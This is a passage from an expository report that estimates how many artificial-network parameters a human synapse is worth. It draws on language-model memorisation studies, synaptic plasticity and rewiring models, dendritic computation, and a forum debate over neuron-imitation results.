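Song and Ye (2026) measured a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, although each weight took up 32 bits of memory. Grokking is when a model memorises its training examples first and only much later gets new examples right. To compare model sizes, the researchers measured how many random labels their models could memorise. Each example had four random tokens and one of 115 possible labels, so each label contained 6.8 bits of information.

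| Task | Study | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, 1,000 appearances each | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 million–500 million | about 2 |
| Invented facts, 100 appearances each | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 million–500 million | about 1 |
| Random text | Morris and colleagues | 100,000–20 million | 3.5–3.8 |
| Random text, all weights | Tan and colleagues | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
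| Random text, adapters | Tan and colleagues | 12,000–197,000 | 2.0–3.4 |
| Random labels | Song and Ye | 5,600–20,700 | about 0.8 |

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. With random text, every token a model memorises counts towards its measured capacity. In the biographies only the facts count, though the model also has to learn the sentences around them and connect each detail to the right person. Song and Ye counted only the label, not anything the model retained about the four input tokens.

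Measured capacity also depends on training time. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The first figure is almost a quarter lower than the last. Training time probably also explains the difference in capacity between 100 and 1,000 appearances of a fact.

Song and Ye's training method probably kept their figure low. It pulled every weight strongly towards zero at each step and randomly switched off a fifth of certain signals. Both practices discourage memorising, and Song and Ye chose them to study grokking, not to fill the models. Tan and colleagues didn't pull weights towards zero at all. Song and Ye's models were also tiny, which probably lowered the figure further. Song and Ye describe their results as amounts their models achieved, not as limits, and they didn't test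 how much each cause contributed.

How much a weight can store also depends on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight in the layers that process each token separately and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. When they put an adapter on an untrained model with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the model's outputs were too weak to make any token more than about 2% likely. Adding one trainable number to scale up the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits.

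Their result is a good reason not to treat bits per parameter as a constant. A single change elsewhere in the network more than quadrupled what the adapter could store, even though the number and precision of its weights stayed the same. A synapse's storage could depend just as much on the circuit around it.

### Networks with very coarse weights

Most of the 16 or 32 bits in an ordinary weight seem to be unnecessary, as expected if a parameter stores only 2 to 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained models to 8 bits, and the models still stored 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut this to 0.7. Four bits have room for 2 bits of knowledge, but training had spread that knowledge across finer differences between weights, which the rounding erased.

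Models can do better if their training takes the coarse weights into account. *ParetoQ* (Liu et al., 2025) compared language models with weights of 4 bits or fewer, including ternary weights, which have three possible values and so take 1.58 bits. For a given amount of memory, models with ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit weights performed about equally well, and generally better than those with 1-bit or 4-bit weights. A ternary model with 600 million parameters was more accurate than the best earlier ternary model, which had 3 billion.

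A gigabyte holds 4 billion 2-bit weights or 2 billion 4-bit weights, so a 2-bit model needs about twice as many parameters as a 4-bit model to do as well. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat lower precision in training as a reduction in the effective number of parameters. They fitted their formula to more than 465 training runs and checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They also found that a larger model with coarser weights can be the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

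A network can therefore be capable even if each synapse has only a few strength levels. But such a synapse should count as less than one 16-bit parameter.

### The exchange rate between synapses and parameters

These measurements can replace the 4 bits that the earlier estimate assumed for each parameter. The estimates of synaptic precision run from 0.78 bits in mouse visual cortex to 4.7 in rat CA1, and the measurements on language models run from about 0.8 to 3.6 bits. (Using Tan and colleagues' 3.95 as the top figure would make little difference.) Dividing bits per synapse by bits per parameter gives the number of parameters that one synapse is worth:

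| Bits per synapse | 0.8 bits per parameter | 2 bits per parameter | 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4.7 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Even the extreme combinations change the parameter count by less than a factor of ten in either direction. Six parameters per synapse isn't very plausible, because it requires every synapse to be as precise as those in CA1 and every parameter to store as little as in Song and Ye's tiny models. One or two bits per synapse is a more reasonable guess for the whole brain. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, that gives between 0.3 and 1 parameters per synapse.

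The weakness of this calculation is that the two figures it divides measure different things. Bits per synapse is a storage capacity estimated from anatomy, while bits per parameter is the amount of information researchers recovered from trained models. Nobody has recovered a known set of memories from brain tissue and divided their size in bits by the number of synapses.

The perceptron allows a fairer comparison because the same measure applies to synapses and network weights. A weight with a fixed sign, like a synapse, stores 0.59 bits with two levels and 0.97 bits with 26, while a weight that can take any value stores 2 bits. The ratio of synapse to weight is therefore 0.3 to 0.5, in the lower part of the more plausible range. This assumes ideal learning in both, and the ratio would be much lower if the brain's learning rule were as inefficient as Hopfield's. As far as strength alone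 is concerned, using different measures for the two can only make synapses look better than they are, because a synapse can't give back more information than its strength can hold.

For 100 trillion synapses, an exchange rate of 0.2 to 6 parameters per synapse gives 20 to 600 trillion parameters. The more plausible range of 0.3 to 1, which replaces the earlier range of 0.25 to 0.5, gives 30 to 100 trillion.

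## What plasticity adds: hidden variables and rewiring

The range of 0.3 to 1 parameters per synapse is based only on the strength of each synapse. Learning may also change how a synapse responds to a burst of spikes and how easily its strength changes later. The brain can also remove one synapse and grow another elsewhere. Any of these changes could hold information that a measurement of strength misses.

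### How a synapse changes

Synapses can undergo lasting strengthening, called long-term potentiation, or lasting weakening, called long-term depression. Either can happen when the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire within about 50 milliseconds of each other. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, estimate that two neurons firing at random twice a second will fire this close together about once every five seconds.

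*Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes how potentiation first alters molecules already in the synapse, such as the protein CaMKII. These set off reactions that switch on genes and produce new proteins, which can permanently change the synapse's shape. None of the molecules known to take part lasts a lifetime, so new molecules must somehow take on the state of the old ones. The receiving side of an excitatory synapse has more than 1,000 kinds of protein. Fewer than 10% are neurotransmitter receptors, and most of the rest seem to have signalling and regulatory roles.

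Short-term plasticity fades within seconds or less. The standard model, which Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram developed in the late 1990s, has two variables. One, x, is the share of the synapse's neurotransmitter that is ready for release. The other, u, is the fraction of that supply that a spike releases. Each spike has three effects in turn:

1. u rises to u + U × (1 − u).
2. The receiving neuron gets a response of A × u × x.
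3. x falls by u × x.

Between spikes, x recovers towards 1 and u falls back towards 0, each at its own speed. The table shows the responses to three spikes so close together that x has no time to recover, with A set to 1.

| Synapse | First spike | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressing (U = 0.5, u resets at once) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Facilitating (U = 0.1, u doesn't reset) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

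The variables u and x record the last few spikes, so they resemble the changing outputs of units in an artificial network more than its weights. U and the two recovery speeds are closer to parameters, but they depend largely on which types of neuron the synapse joins. One axon can form facilitating synapses on one type of cell and depressing synapses on another. A model could store one set of these constants for each pair of neuron types, which would add almost nothing to a parameter count in the trillions.

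U may be an exception. Markram and Tsodyks reported in 1996 that potentiation could increase the response to the first spike of a burst without increasing the later ones. A rise in A would have scaled them all equally, so U seems to have changed instead. If learning sets A and U separately at most synapses, then most synapses have two learned quantities. One experiment of this kind is only weak evidence for that.

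Synapses also differ in how readily they change, and this too depends on their history, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. Fusi cites a 2005 experiment in which synapses became more resistant to depression after a long series of potentiations. Metaplasticity does not affect the signals a synapse currently transmits. Theorists became interested in it mainly because simple synapses proved so bad at keeping memories.

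### New memories overwrite old ones

In the early 1990s, a group led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories replaced old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. Earlier models such as Hopfield's had avoided this problem by letting connections grow stronger or weaker without limit. In these models, each old memory keeps its full signal, noise from other memories builds up slowly, and the number of memories that survive is proportional to the number of synapses, N.

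A synapse with only two strengths behaves very differently. Suppose each new memory changes a synapse with probability q. A memory starts with a trace in a fraction q of the synapses, and after t more memories the fraction that still carry it is

q × (1 − q)ᵗ ≈ q × e^(−qt).

The signal is N times this fraction, while random differences among the synapses produce noise of about √N. The signal sinks to the level of the noise after roughly

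t = ln(q√N) / q

further memories. If q is 1, a million synapses keep a memory for only about seven more, and a billion for about ten. With one change every five seconds, Fusi and colleagues put these lifetimes at about 30 seconds and a minute. A thousand times as many synapses buys half a minute.

Memories last longer when synapses are slow to change, but they start out with a weaker signal. Setting q to e/√N gives the longest lifetime, √N/e memories, or about half an hour for a million synapses. At that setting, even a new memory's signal is only 2.7 times the noise, however many synapses there are.

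Memories can also last longer if synapses have more levels of strength, by a factor of up to m² for m levels. The 26 levels found in rat CA1 could therefore extend a lifetime of 30 seconds to nearly six hours. This gain requires a close balance between potentiation and depression, and the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of synapses.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008) analysed the same problem in bits in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*. Their model neuron receives an endless stream of random patterns and has to distinguish the ones it has received before from new ones. A pattern it always recognises counts as one bit. They added up the information about patterns of every age, divided by the number of synapses, and searched for the learning rule that gave the most information per synapse.

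Two-level synapses stored at most about 0.11 bits each, and only up to a critical number of synapses per neuron. Beyond that, the total stored grew with the square root of the number of synapses, so four times as many synapses stored only twice as much. When 0.5% of inputs were active at a time, the critical number was close to the roughly 10,000 synapses on a hippocampal neuron. For neurons with many more synapses than the critical number, capacity at first rose in proportion to the number of strength levels, then levelled off.

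Having only two levels does not fully explain the low figure. Continuous synapses with no limits also stored only about 0.11 bits in this task, and two-level synapses stored two to four times as much when the neuron had to learn associations instead. But some ways of reaching 0.11 bits are of little use as memory. When half the inputs are active and there are few synapses, the best rule rewrites every synapse for every pattern, so the neuron recognises only the latest pattern.

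Barrett and van Rossum predicted that, for sparse patterns, 67% of synapses should be weak at any time. In mouse visual cortex, 77% of spines are small, which is fairly close to that prediction, though many other learning rules could produce a similar split.

### Variables inside the synapse

Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse can learn quickly and forget slowly. The synapse has two strengths, each with a series of internal states. In the first state, a suitable event always flips the synapse to the other strength. In the second it does so half the time, in the third a quarter of the time, and so on. Repeated potentiation can't make a strong synapse any stronger, but it can move the synapse into deeper states, where depression is less likely to flip it. A synapse that does flip starts again in the first state of the other strength.

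At any moment, some synapses are in easily changed states and hold recent memories, while others are in resistant states and hold older ones. The memory signal therefore fades roughly as 1/t^0.75 instead of exponentially. The paper estimates that a memory stored in a million synapses lasts about 14 hours, compared with 30 seconds for simple switches. That estimate leaves out a constant, and the paper's fitted formula, with 15 states for each strength, gives a little over an hour.

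Much of this benefit doesn't require a synapse to have a hidden history. According to Fusi, lifetime grows with N in the same way for a mixed population of simple switches, some permanently fast and some permanently slow. The cascade still does better by a constant factor, and its initial signal is stronger.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, went further by letting information flow in both directions between fast and slow variables. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, potentiation pours liquid in, and depression takes some out. The level uₖ in beaker k changes as

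Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ),

where Cₖ is the size of the beaker and gₖ the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so every step along the row is about four times slower. A new memory raises or lowers the first beaker at once and then spreads down the row. The slow beakers later pull the first one back towards its older level.

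The signal now fades as 1/√t, which is about as slowly as it can without the strength growing without limit. The number of beakers needed grows only with the logarithm of the lifetime. Twelve of them cover about 2²⁵, or 34 million, memories, which would take 64 years to store at one a minute. The beakers don't need to be precise, since the model worked almost as well when the number of levels shrank along the row, down to two in the last beaker.

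The table compares how the lifetime of a memory grows with N. The examples use a million synapses and one change every five seconds. They ignore constants, so they are useful only for rough comparison.

| Type of synapse | Lifetime grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, quick to change | log N | 30 seconds |
| Two levels, slow to change | √N | half an hour |
| Cascade | √N to N^(2/3) | 14 hours |
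| Linked beakers | N / log N | 4 days |
| No limits on strength | N | 2 months |

Benna and Fusi say that for a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, increasing capacity from √N to nearly N could multiply it by almost ten million. Dividing by log N, as their formula requires, reduces that to about 300,000. They also caution that only synapses with independent inputs count towards N, which reduces the gain even more. In a Hopfield network, N is then the number of synapses on one neuron, not in the whole network. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, the gain is about 11-fold, or 100-fold without the logarithm.

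*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) reports a general limit that fits these results. Lahiri and Ganguli showed that if each of a neuron's N synapses has two strengths and M internal states, the neuron's memories can't last longer than about √N × M. To reach a lifetime of N, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would need about 100 internal states per synapse, and specifying which state a synapse is in would take about 6.6 bits.

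### Evidence for hidden variables

The resistance that builds up after repeated potentiation is direct evidence that a synapse's state includes more than its strength. Benna and Fusi also cite models that could fit laboratory results only with at least three variables per synapse. People's forgetting often follows a power law, as the cascade and beaker models predict, but the rate differs between experiments. People also rehearse what they remember, which the models leave out.

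None of this shows that a synapse has a row of a dozen finely matched variables. The beaker model's memory performance drops sharply if potentiation and depression are out of balance. The fast and slow variables also need not be in the same synapse. Benna and Fusi suggest that the fast ones could be in the hippocampus and the slow ones in long-range connections in the cortex. In that case, the variables are ordinary strengths of different synapses, and a count of synapses already includes them.

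When Barrett and van Rossum optimised a six-state cascade synapse, it stored fewer bits than a synapse that used its six states as six levels of strength, except when the neuron had so few synapses that all designs did equally well. They caution that larger cascades might do better. Their measure also scores many faint memories as highly as a few clear ones, which may not reflect what is useful to an animal.

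Synapses may not need a separate hidden variable to resist overwriting, because their strength could do the same job. In *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses*, Feng and Brunel (2024) simulated synapses whose strength can take any value but drifts towards one of two preferred values. A small change from one memory wears off, and it often takes several such changes to move the synapse to the other preferred value. When the two values were the right distance apart, the number of memories the network could store grew as a power of its size, but with a single preferred value it grew only as the logarithm. Strengths clustered around two preferred values would look much like the two overlapping groups of spines in mouse cortex.

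Benna and Fusi propose a test in which an experimenter potentiates and depresses one synapse in random order about 1,000 times and measures the correlation between its strength at one time and its strength later. In their model, this correlation falls linearly with the logarithm of the delay. It falls more steeply in models that forget faster.

### Whether hidden variables count as parameters

Artificial networks have hidden variables too, during training. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the direction and size of the correction that the latest examples call for, they change at each step as

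m → 0.9m + 0.1g

v → 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and the weight then moves by an amount proportional to m/√v. The first average smooths out the corrections. The second makes a weight take smaller steps if its recent corrections have been large, which is a kind of metaplasticity. A network with a trillion parameters needs two trillion of these extra numbers while it trains. Developers can delete them afterwards, because the finished network never uses them to produce an answer, and nobody describes such a network as having three trillion parameters.

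The slow beakers are less disposable than Adam's averages. Adam's longer average reaches back about a thousand steps, while a slow beaker could hold a trace of something from years ago and later push the synapse's strength back towards its earlier value. A copy of the brain would need only the strengths if plasticity stopped completely, but if learning continued, a copy without the slow variables would gradually forget things that the original kept.

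But a synapse needs this protection because its strength has so few levels and it has to learn from each event as it happens. Neither limit applies to an artificial weight. According to Benna and Fusi, a simple synapse could reach a lifetime proportional to N if its strength had about √N levels, which they consider unrealistic for biology. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs, that is 100 levels, and an 8-bit weight has 256. Developers can also mix old examples with new ones during training. Even in theory, the beakers bring a synapse close to the performance of a simple unlimited weight but never beyond it, so they should count as part of what makes a synapse worth one parameter. A system that had to learn for decades without seeing old data again might need extra memory for each weight, but that memory would be for training.

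### Choosing which neurons to connect

Rewiring is a stronger reason to count extra parameters, because it changes the signals that neurons send. In about one cubic millimetre of cortex, containing 100,000 neurons, the chance that one neuron connects to another is only about 10%. For about 50% of pairs, an axon and a dendrite pass close enough for a synapse to grow. There are therefore roughly five possible sites for each actual synapse. Structural plasticity is the growth and removal of synapses at these sites.

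If rewiring can connect a synapse to any one of K neurons, the choice of partner can store up to log₂ K bits. For 100,000 neurons, that is 16.6 bits, several times the 4.7 bits that the size of a CA1 spine can store. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) conclude from this kind of calculation that changes in strength may store a negligible amount of information compared with rewiring (*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*).

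In their model, each possible site is empty, holds a silent synapse or holds a stable working one. Synapses sprout at random. A synapse becomes stable if repeated activity marks its site as useful for a memory. Otherwise, it soon disappears and another sprouts elsewhere. Over many repetitions, the synapses gather at the useful sites while their total number stays fixed.

Their highest figures come from counting only the synapses that remain. A full Willshaw memory stores 0.69 bits per synapse with half its synapses on. Removing the synapses that are off doesn't change what the network can recall, but it halves the number of synapses, so the figure doubles to 1.39 bits per synapse. If only a tiny fraction are on, the figure per remaining synapse can approach log₂ K.

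Realistic networks don't get near that. In *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, Knoblauch and Sommer (2016) calculated capacities for 100,000 neurons with the connection rates given above, where each memory activated 50 or 500 neurons. Their best model with rewiring used two-level synapses, with the threshold for switching one on chosen to keep the share of working synapses constant.

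| Network | Memories of 50 neurons | Memories of 500 neurons | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willshaw, fixed wiring | almost none | 13,000 | below 0.07 |
| Willshaw, with rewiring | 800,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 and 0.06 |
| Best two-level model, with rewiring | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Best continuous weights, fixed wiring | not stated | not stated | below 0.25 |

Rewiring greatly increases the number of small memories that fit, but the fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where it slightly more than doubles the bits per synapse. Knoblauch and Sommer also suggest that one synapse in their model may correspond to about four real synapses between the same two cells, which would reduce 0.6 bits per model synapse to 0.15 bits per real one. Based on the human sample described earlier, which averaged 1.04 to 1.6 synapses per connection, the correction may be smaller.

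Rewiring is also slow, and it needs something to keep marking the right sites, such as replay of the memory by the hippocampus. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that rewiring could explain why people learn more from several short sessions than from one long one, since new synapses have time to grow between sessions. But beakers that overflow when potentiation comes too fast explain the same effect, so the effect can't be used to distinguish rewiring from hidden variables. The rewiring model also predicts that the best gap between sessions doesn't depend on how long people have to remember the material, but Knoblauch and Sommer acknowledge that experiments found it does.

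### What wiring costs in an artificial network

Most artificial networks are dense, meaning that every possible connection between two layers has a weight, and there is no wiring to store. In a sparse network, most of those weights are missing, and the program has to keep a record of which ones exist. It can list the position of each connection or store a map with one bit for every possible site. The theoretical minimum, for a fraction d of sites in use, is

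[d × log₂(1/d) + (1 − d) × log₂(1/(1 − d))] / d bits per connection.

| Way to record the wiring | 10% of sites in use | 20% of sites in use |
|---|---|---|
| List, 100,000 possible partners | 17 bits | 17 bits |
| Map of all sites | 10 bits | 5 bits |
| Theoretical minimum | 4.7 bits | 3.6 bits |

The list takes more bits because it also records the order of a neuron's partners, which doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter in the brain either, so a neuron that fills 10,000 of 50,000 possible sites stores at most 3.6 bits per synapse in its choice of partners, not 16.6. (The larger figure would be right for a neuron with only one synapse.) Some of those 3.6 bits must reflect chance or innate wiring instead of learning.

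A dense network could imitate all this with a weight at every possible site, but that would take five parameters per synapse, or 500 trillion, and most would be wasted because they would be set to zero. At 2 bits per parameter, the 3.6 bits are equivalent to at most 1.8 parameters, in addition to the one for the synapse's strength. The doubling that Knoblauch and Sommer calculated suggests about one extra parameter.

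Plasticity therefore multiplies the implied parameter count by 1 to 3, and 2 is a reasonable guess. Nearly all of the increase comes from rewiring. With 100 trillion synapses, that gives 100 to 300 trillion parameters. If learning also sets U separately at every synapse, the upper end rises to nearly 400 trillion.

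## Dendrites: when a neuron does more than add up its inputs

The factor of 1 to 3 for plasticity is still based on the assumption that a neuron adds up its inputs. In a weighted sum, a synapse's location on the neuron makes no difference. On a real dendrite, two synapses active together can have a larger effect if they share a branch than if they are far apart. A synapse's position could then hold information that its strength doesn't, and it might take many network units to match one neuron.

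### How a branch amplifies its inputs

Much of this effect comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel found at most excitatory synapses in the cortex. It opens when neurotransmitter binds to it, but at a neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the opening. Only a rise in voltage drives the ion out. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated these receptors with a standard formula. At V millivolts, the unblocked share is roughly

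1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08V)).

That is 1.3% at −70 millivolts, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20. When many neighbouring synapses are active at once, they raise the local voltage. This unblocks more receptors, which raises the voltage further and produces an NMDA spike, a surge in voltage that stays mostly within one branch and lasts tens of milliseconds. Some dendrites also have sodium and calcium channels that produce other spikes.

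Many synapses must be active to start an NMDA spike. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues switched on more and more synapses along one branch of a simulated human neuron. The response began to rise steeply at about 35 synapses. When they gave the same neuron synapses modelled on a rat's, the response stayed linear up to about 50.

### The two-layer neuron

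In 2001, the neuroscientists Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel treated each branch as a small unit of its own. Their two-layer neuron computes

output = g( Σⱼ b( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) ).

The inner sum adds up the inputs to branch j, and b is the branch's response to that sum. The outer sum adds up the branches at the cell body, and g turns the total into firing. If b returned its input unchanged, the formula would reduce to the ordinary weighted sum.

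Suppose a neuron has two branches. Axons A and B each form a synapse on the first branch, and C and D each form one on the second. All four synapses have strength 1. Each branch squares the sum of its inputs, and the neuron fires if the two results add up to more than 3.

| Active axons | Total with A, B together and C, D together | Total after B and C swap branches |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2² + 0² = 4, fires | 1² + 1² = 2, silent |
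| C and D | 0² + 2² = 4, fires | 1² + 1² = 2, silent |
| A and C | 1² + 1² = 2, silent | 2² + 0² = 4, fires |
| B and D | 1² + 1² = 2, silent | 0² + 2² = 4, fires |

The swap changes what the neuron responds to, although the same axons connect to it with the same strengths. There are three ways to pair four axons, so the positions can store log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, or 0.4 bits per synapse.

No ordinary unit can do this, whatever its weights. Firing for A with B and for C with D requires the four weights to add up to more than twice the unit's threshold, but staying silent for A with C and for B with D requires the same four weights to add up to no more than twice the threshold.

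Poirazi and Mel estimated capacity by counting the distinguishable ways to wire a neuron whose synapses all have the same strength. If the branches are linear, all that matters is how many of the neuron's s synapses come from each of d available axons. If it has m nonlinear branches with k synapses each, it also matters which axons share a branch. For one neuron, the counts in bits are

linear: log₂ (s + d − 1 choose s)

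nonlinear: log₂ (F + m − 1 choose m), where F = (k + d − 1 choose k).

With 10,000 synapses, 100 branches and 10,000 available axons, this gives about 20,000 bits for the linear neuron and 80,000 for the nonlinear one, or 2 and 8 bits per synapse. With only 1,000 available axons, it gives about 4,800 and 47,000 bits, almost a tenfold difference. Poirazi and Mel suggested that long-term memory might be stored mainly in which synapses contact which branches, rather than in the overall strength of the connection between two neurons.

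These figures are upper limits because they count arrangements rather than memories a neuron could recall. They also assume that any axon can reach any branch and that branches don't influence one another. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a modelling study, drops the second assumption by counting how many NMDA spikes can occur at once without interacting. Its count is a lower limit, since branches interfere less when they are active at different times.

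Even so, a two-layer neuron hardly has more weights than synapses. A network could imitate the neuron above with 100 small units, one for each branch, but its 10,000 synapses would still need only 10,000 weights. Giving every branch its own adjustable strength would add 100 more, or 1%.

### Seven layers to imitate one neuron

Trying to reproduce everything a neuron does gives a much larger estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They fed it random spikes through 1,278 inputs, half excitatory and half inhibitory, then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

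Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network succeeded with seven layers of 128 units and about 10 million parameters. This type of network processes a window of recent input and applies the same weights at every moment. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version, gives a range of five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) turned this into the widely repeated figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron.

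Its predictions explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes, the researchers measured the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect prediction gives 1, and the network reached 0.9911. Quanta Magazine described this as 99% accuracy, but that is a different measure. The simulated cell fired about once a second, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of milliseconds. At the threshold the researchers used to turn scores into spikes, the network flagged 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which makes about two false alarms for every real spike. (Some of these were spikes that it had placed a millisecond too early or too late.)

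When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, with an AUC of 0.9913. They also simulated one branch of another cell with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with four hidden units could predict the branch's effect on the cell body. One of those units had learned to detect inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. So the network's depth reflects a real property of dendrites.

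The first layer needs 128 × 1,278 ≈ 164,000 weights for each millisecond of past input it covers, so a 50-millisecond window would account for about 8 million of the 10 million parameters. Removing the NMDA receptors cut the number of units sevenfold but may have cut the number of parameters by much less.

A simpler test in the same paper confirms that the method inflates the count. The researchers imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no dendrites and just adds up inputs that fade over time. It had 100 synapses. The excitatory ones all had the same strength, and so did the inhibitory ones. One artificial unit was enough to imitate it, but that unit had a weight for every synapse at each of the last 80 milliseconds, for a total of 8,000 weights, or 80 per synapse.

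### The same neuron with 5,329 parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller network with a different design might reproduce the neuron's behavior. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found such a design in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their ELM neuron has 10 to 20 memory units instead of separate weights for every past millisecond. Each unit holds a number that fades at its own rate, and a small network updates these numbers as new spikes arrive.

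A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs along 45 virtual branches and passes only the branch totals to the small network. This resembles the two-layer neuron, except that the nonlinear step can also combine several branches. When the researchers shuffled the inputs so that neighbours no longer shared a branch, the model's accuracy fell.

The table compares these models on the same simulated cell. The researchers treated an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. The simulated cell received about as much input as a cell with 10,000 real synapses would, so the last column divides by 10,000 instead of 1,278.

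| Model | Parameters | AUC | Per input | Per real synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 7,800 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 208 | 27 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 41 | 5 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Smallest good Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

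At 7,800 parameters per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would correspond to 780 quadrillion parameters, not far below the 10¹⁸ that Wright and colleagues thought possible. At the smallest Branch-ELM's ratio, they would correspond to 420 trillion. The ratio can't be a property of the neuron, because a better network design changes it almost 2,000-fold.

The last row still shows that a weighted sum with one weight per input isn't enough to *simulate* this cell, even if the sum fades over time. That model's AUC is about ten times further from perfect than the Branch-ELM's. Part of the gap may come from a poor fit, since Spieler and colleagues suspect that the simple model stayed below its firing threshold.

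### What the fitted parameters describe

In the simulated layer 5 cell, synapses of the same type, excitatory or inhibitory, all had the same maximum strength, and none of these strengths had been learned. All 10 million parameters therefore describe the cell's shape, its channels and how voltage spreads through it, rather than any memory.

A model of many such cells could reuse most of these parameters, which is another case of weight sharing. Its size would be

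parameters = cell types × parameters per type + synapses × learned quantities per synapse.

Suppose the brain has 10,000 types of neuron and each type needs its own 10 million parameters. Together the types need 100 billion parameters, which adds 0.1% to the count for 100 trillion synapses with one learned strength each. With 5,329 parameters per type, they need only about 53 million.

Beniaguev and colleagues drew the same distinction, proposing that plasticity in a real neuron changes only the input layer of the equivalent network, while the weights in the hidden layers stay fixed. If the brain's circuits work like this, they are deeper than a network with one unit per neuron but have about as many learned weights as synapses.

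A model that only has to perform as well as a brain could give every cell of a type the same dendrite and let the synapses adapt to it. Two cells of the same type never have exactly the same branches, but learning doesn't set most of a dendrite's shape. In the smallest Branch-ELM, 45 × 65 = 2,925 parameters are weights on inputs (more than the 1,278 inputs because the virtual branches overlap), and about 2,400 describe how the branches combine. If each of the neocortex's 20 billion neurons needed its own 2,400 parameters for combining branches, that would add 48 trillion parameters, or half a parameter per synapse.

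Learning may also change the branches themselves. Spieler and colleagues cite experiments on plasticity outside synapses, though how much of it happens is still disputed. Human pyramidal neurons have an average of 54 branches on their upper dendrites and 61 on their lower ones, according to figures cited in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026). One learned strength per branch would therefore add only about 1% to the parameter count for a cell with 10,000 synapses.

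### The transistor analogy

The result started a debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. St Jules (2021) suggested in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* that comparisons that ignore this result might underestimate the computational power of animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that the experiment lacked a control in the other direction. Simulated biological neurons might also be bad at imitating artificial ones, and a large overhead both ways would show only that the two kinds of neuron differ. He added that the overhead could shrink when a network imitates many neurons together. The integrate-and-fire test partly addresses the first point and supports Irving, because it took 80 weights per synapse to imitate even a neuron that only adds up its inputs.

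Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms might inform AI safety, expected most of the extra complexity to be useless. Describing a transistor on a digital chip to a first approximation takes three equations and 22 parameters, but the chip uses it only as an on-off switch. Another commenter compared the neuron to a falling leaf, whose path is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to computing.

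St Jules replied that a neuron isn't like a leaf, because changing its synapses can make it compute many different useful things. A neuron may have more usable degrees of freedom than an artificial unit with the same number of inputs. The failure of one artificial unit to imitate the cell is at least weak evidence for this, since success would have nearly ruled it out. The commenter who had made the leaf comparison agreed but thought the evidence very weak, because almost everything in biology is hard to simulate. By the end, St Jules considered tenfold a reasonable guess.

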